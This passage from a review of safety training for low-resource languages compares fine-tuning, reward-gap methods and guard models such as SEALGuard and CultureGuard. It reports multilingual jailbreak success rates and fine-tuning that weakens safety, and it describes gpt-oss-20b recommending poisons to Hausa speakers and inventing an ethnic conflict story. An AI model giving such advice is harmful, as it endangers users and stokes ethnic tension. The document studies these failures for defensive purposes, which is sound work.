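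| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

All ten models lost more points on the language score than on the safety score between English and the African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, lost about two points for safety and 13 for language. The two scores measure different things, so the points aren't strictly comparable.

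The judges also make mistakes. In the Hausa study, the version fine-tuned on gold and silver data wrongly described *dahu* as an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated this answer helpful and high quality. Some models often fail to return a judgment. Azime and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed 70.8% of judgments on harmful requests in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 0.1%, and human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of its labels.

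### Getting by with fewer examples

A developer may need far fewer than 10,000 examples if the model is already safe in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, used 100 preference pairs, which Google Translate put into six other languages. Their method compares how probable the model finds a safe reply and an unsafe one, averaged over the tokens in each:

gap = log P(safe) / N_safe − log P(unsafe) / N_unsafe.

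In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token in a safe reply was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as one in an unsafe reply, but in Swahili it was only 1.05 times as probable. Training moves each pair's Swahili gap towards its English gap. A second term in the loss limits how much the model's internal representation of the English requests changes.

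The table gives attack success rates on the MultiJail benchmark after different kinds of training on the same data. CPO, or contrastive preference optimisation, is another way of learning from pairs of replies.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
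| CPO | 22.9% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Reward gap (MPO) | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks, so the model may have improved partly by understanding more requests. The improvement depended on using English as the standard. When they used the Swahili gap as the target instead, attack success in Swahili rose to 81.9%.

Another approach is to translate a large amount of preference data and discard the bad translations, as in the Hindi study with 40,000 filtered examples. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a 405-billion-parameter Llama model translated the data, because standard translation programs garble code, formulas and web addresses, and that an automatic filter then scored the translations. Large models are proficient enough in Hindi for this to work, but they would be poor at both translating and filtering in a language where they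 have little proficiency.

### Guard models for particular languages

A guard model doesn't need to write good Hausa, because a developer can pay a Hausa speaker once to write the message that users see when the model blocks something.

Existing guard models often do badly outside the main languages. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard-3-8B had an F1 score of 79.5 in English and 56.6 in Burmese. The score of ShieldGemma-2B, Google's smallest guard in the comparison, fell from 42.2 to 3.1. ShieldGemma-2B flagged almost nothing in Burmese, so it raised no false alarms.

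In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) translated 29,604 English requests into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. After they trained their base model on 5% of the requests, or about 1,480 per language, its F1 score rose from 26% to 98%. All the requests were originally in English, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe some as locally sourced.

The 98% probably overstates how well SEALGuard would work in practice. The test requests came from the same translated collections as the training requests. Harmful and harmless requests came from separate collections, so the model could have scored well partly by learning to tell the collections apart.

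In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt the examples to each culture as well as translate them. A language model picked out English examples tied to a particular culture and replaced names, foods, festivals and customs with ones from the target culture. Google Translate then translated all the examples. A filter compared each English original with a translation back into English and discarded the example if its safety label had changed. The finished dataset had 386,661 examples in nine languages, or about 43,000 per language.

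| Guard model | Average F1 across eight test sets |
|---|---|
| Trained in English only | 64.2 |
| With translated examples | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation too | 82.8 |
| With synthetic attacks and more filtering too | 84.2 |

Translation accounts for most of the improvement, and cultural adaptation adds only about one point. However, several of the test sets were translated from English, so they could hardly measure knowledge of local harms. Training on four languages instead of two also improved results across a wider set of 17 languages, and training on more than four helped little further. But the languages the model hadn't trained on were ones like Dutch, Czech and Finnish, which have plenty of text.

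A developer can avoid training in the new language by translating each request into English and screening the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work on toxic text in which this method outperformed multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But the method depends completely on the translator. If machine translation softens harmful language when translating into English, as it does when translating into Hausa, the screen will miss some of it.

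### What translated data miss

The toxic products that gpt-oss-20b recommended to Hausa speakers were an insecticide known locally as *fiya-fiya* and a rat poison containing aluminium phosphide (*shinkafar bera*). Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, also surveyed 61 people about the products. Of the respondents, 98% knew they were toxic, and the rest were unfamiliar with them.

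Inuwa-Dutse mainly blames too little safety training in Hausa, but the sample replies suggest that the model also hadn't learned the words. It described *fiya-fiya* as moringa leaves and *shinkafar bera* as a locust, and listed the latter's contents per 100 grams as if it were a food. Even perfect training against recommending poison wouldn't prevent this mistake if the model misidentified the product as a locust.

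Translating the question into English might not help either. *Shinkafar bera* literally means "mouse's rice", which sounds more like food than poison. An English guard model would need information about the Hausa product to detect the danger.

The same model used a demeaning Hausa proverb in a story. The proverb is about a donkey, but it implies that an imbecile will always be an imbecile. The model also invented a history of conflict between Hausa and Fulani people over bad breath. Data translated from English would cover neither the proverb nor the ethnic tensions that make such a story dangerous in northern Nigeria.

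Azime and colleagues tried to cover such harms by having Grok 3 write country-specific scenarios, which three native speakers of each language checked. The speakers judged at least 98% of the scenarios plausible in nine of the ten languages, but only 84.8% in Wolof, which had the least web text. A model that misidentifies *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison, as a locust also can't write a scenario about people eating the poison, so this method works best for local harms that are already well described in English.

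Native authors can write about harms that no model has learned about. The *AlbanianLLMSafety* dataset (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 requests written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The requests average about nine words and cover 11 subjects, from self-harm to family life. But they are all in standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that people often express local harms in dialect and slang. The dataset also has no model replies, so a developer would have to write them before using it for fine-tuning.

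Some local facts also change too quickly for a fixed dataset to stay current. Pakzad and a colleague found that guard models judging advice to refugees couldn't verify from the text whether an aid organisation existed or a law was still in force, and often approved the advice anyway. When they gave the guards web search, 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, but in one case the search revealed a factual error that the guard without search had missed. Search would presumably help less in a language with few web pages.

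### Training that makes a model less safe

Fine-tuning on a new language can weaken a model's existing safety training, but two accounts of the 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan differ on the cause. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning on new or invented languages. The Hausa study, which has the same lead author, says harmless text in the prompt was enough to cause failures. It links these failures to competition in the model's later layers between the language of the prompt and the earlier safety training.

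Training intended to improve safety can also reduce it. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, CPO raised the attack success rate in English from 14.6% to 22.9% and made the model much less safe in Bengali and Swahili.

The format of the training examples can matter as much as their content. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a small model adapted to African languages on 46,306 examples in two formats. With plain requests and replies, the model's average safety score in the African languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9, though its score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8. When each reply began with a safety label and a category of harm, the safety score fell from 50.5 to 38.5, and the English safety score fell from 70.5 to 65.0. A second model became safer with both formats, so developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another. They would also need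 to retest the other 19 languages after adding a 20th.

### When a language has almost no text

The table lists what each method used and what would probably go wrong in a language with very little text or no usable machine translation. The last column is an inference, because none of these projects covered such a language.

| Method | Data used for each language | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, as in Hausa | 3,000 edited and 7,000 unedited translations | People would have to write the examples, and the model might copy refusals without understanding the requests |
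| Filtered translation, as in Hindi | 40,000 examples | The filter couldn't recognise a good translation |
| Reward gap | 100 translated pairs | The model's probabilities for the replies would mean little |
| Guard model | About 1,480 requests for SEALGuard and 43,000 examples for CultureGuard | The guard couldn't read the language well enough to classify requests |
| Translation before screening | None | There would be no translation to screen |
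| Native authorship, as in Albanian | 2,951 requests | Speakers could write the data, but the model would still have to understand it |

Basic safety coverage for a vital language such as Hausa requires a translator, a few editors and between a hundred and ten thousand examples, which a large company could easily afford. Azime and colleagues used three annotators and a coordinator for each language. Good coverage costs more because it also requires fluent refusals, few false refusals and knowledge of local harms. No version of the model in the Hausa study achieved all of these.

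We don't know the threshold for a still language. The nearest case is Wolof, which has about five million speakers. The web corpus that Azime and colleagues consulted contains only 5 megabytes of Wolof text, slightly more than an English Bible. But Google can translate into Wolof, and the language has trained linguists who could check the results.

One person writing 100 requests a day could produce 3,000 for safety training in six weeks, even in a language that no software supports, so writing the data might not be the hardest part. The model would still need enough text in that language to understand the requests, and the writer would need an agreed way to spell them.
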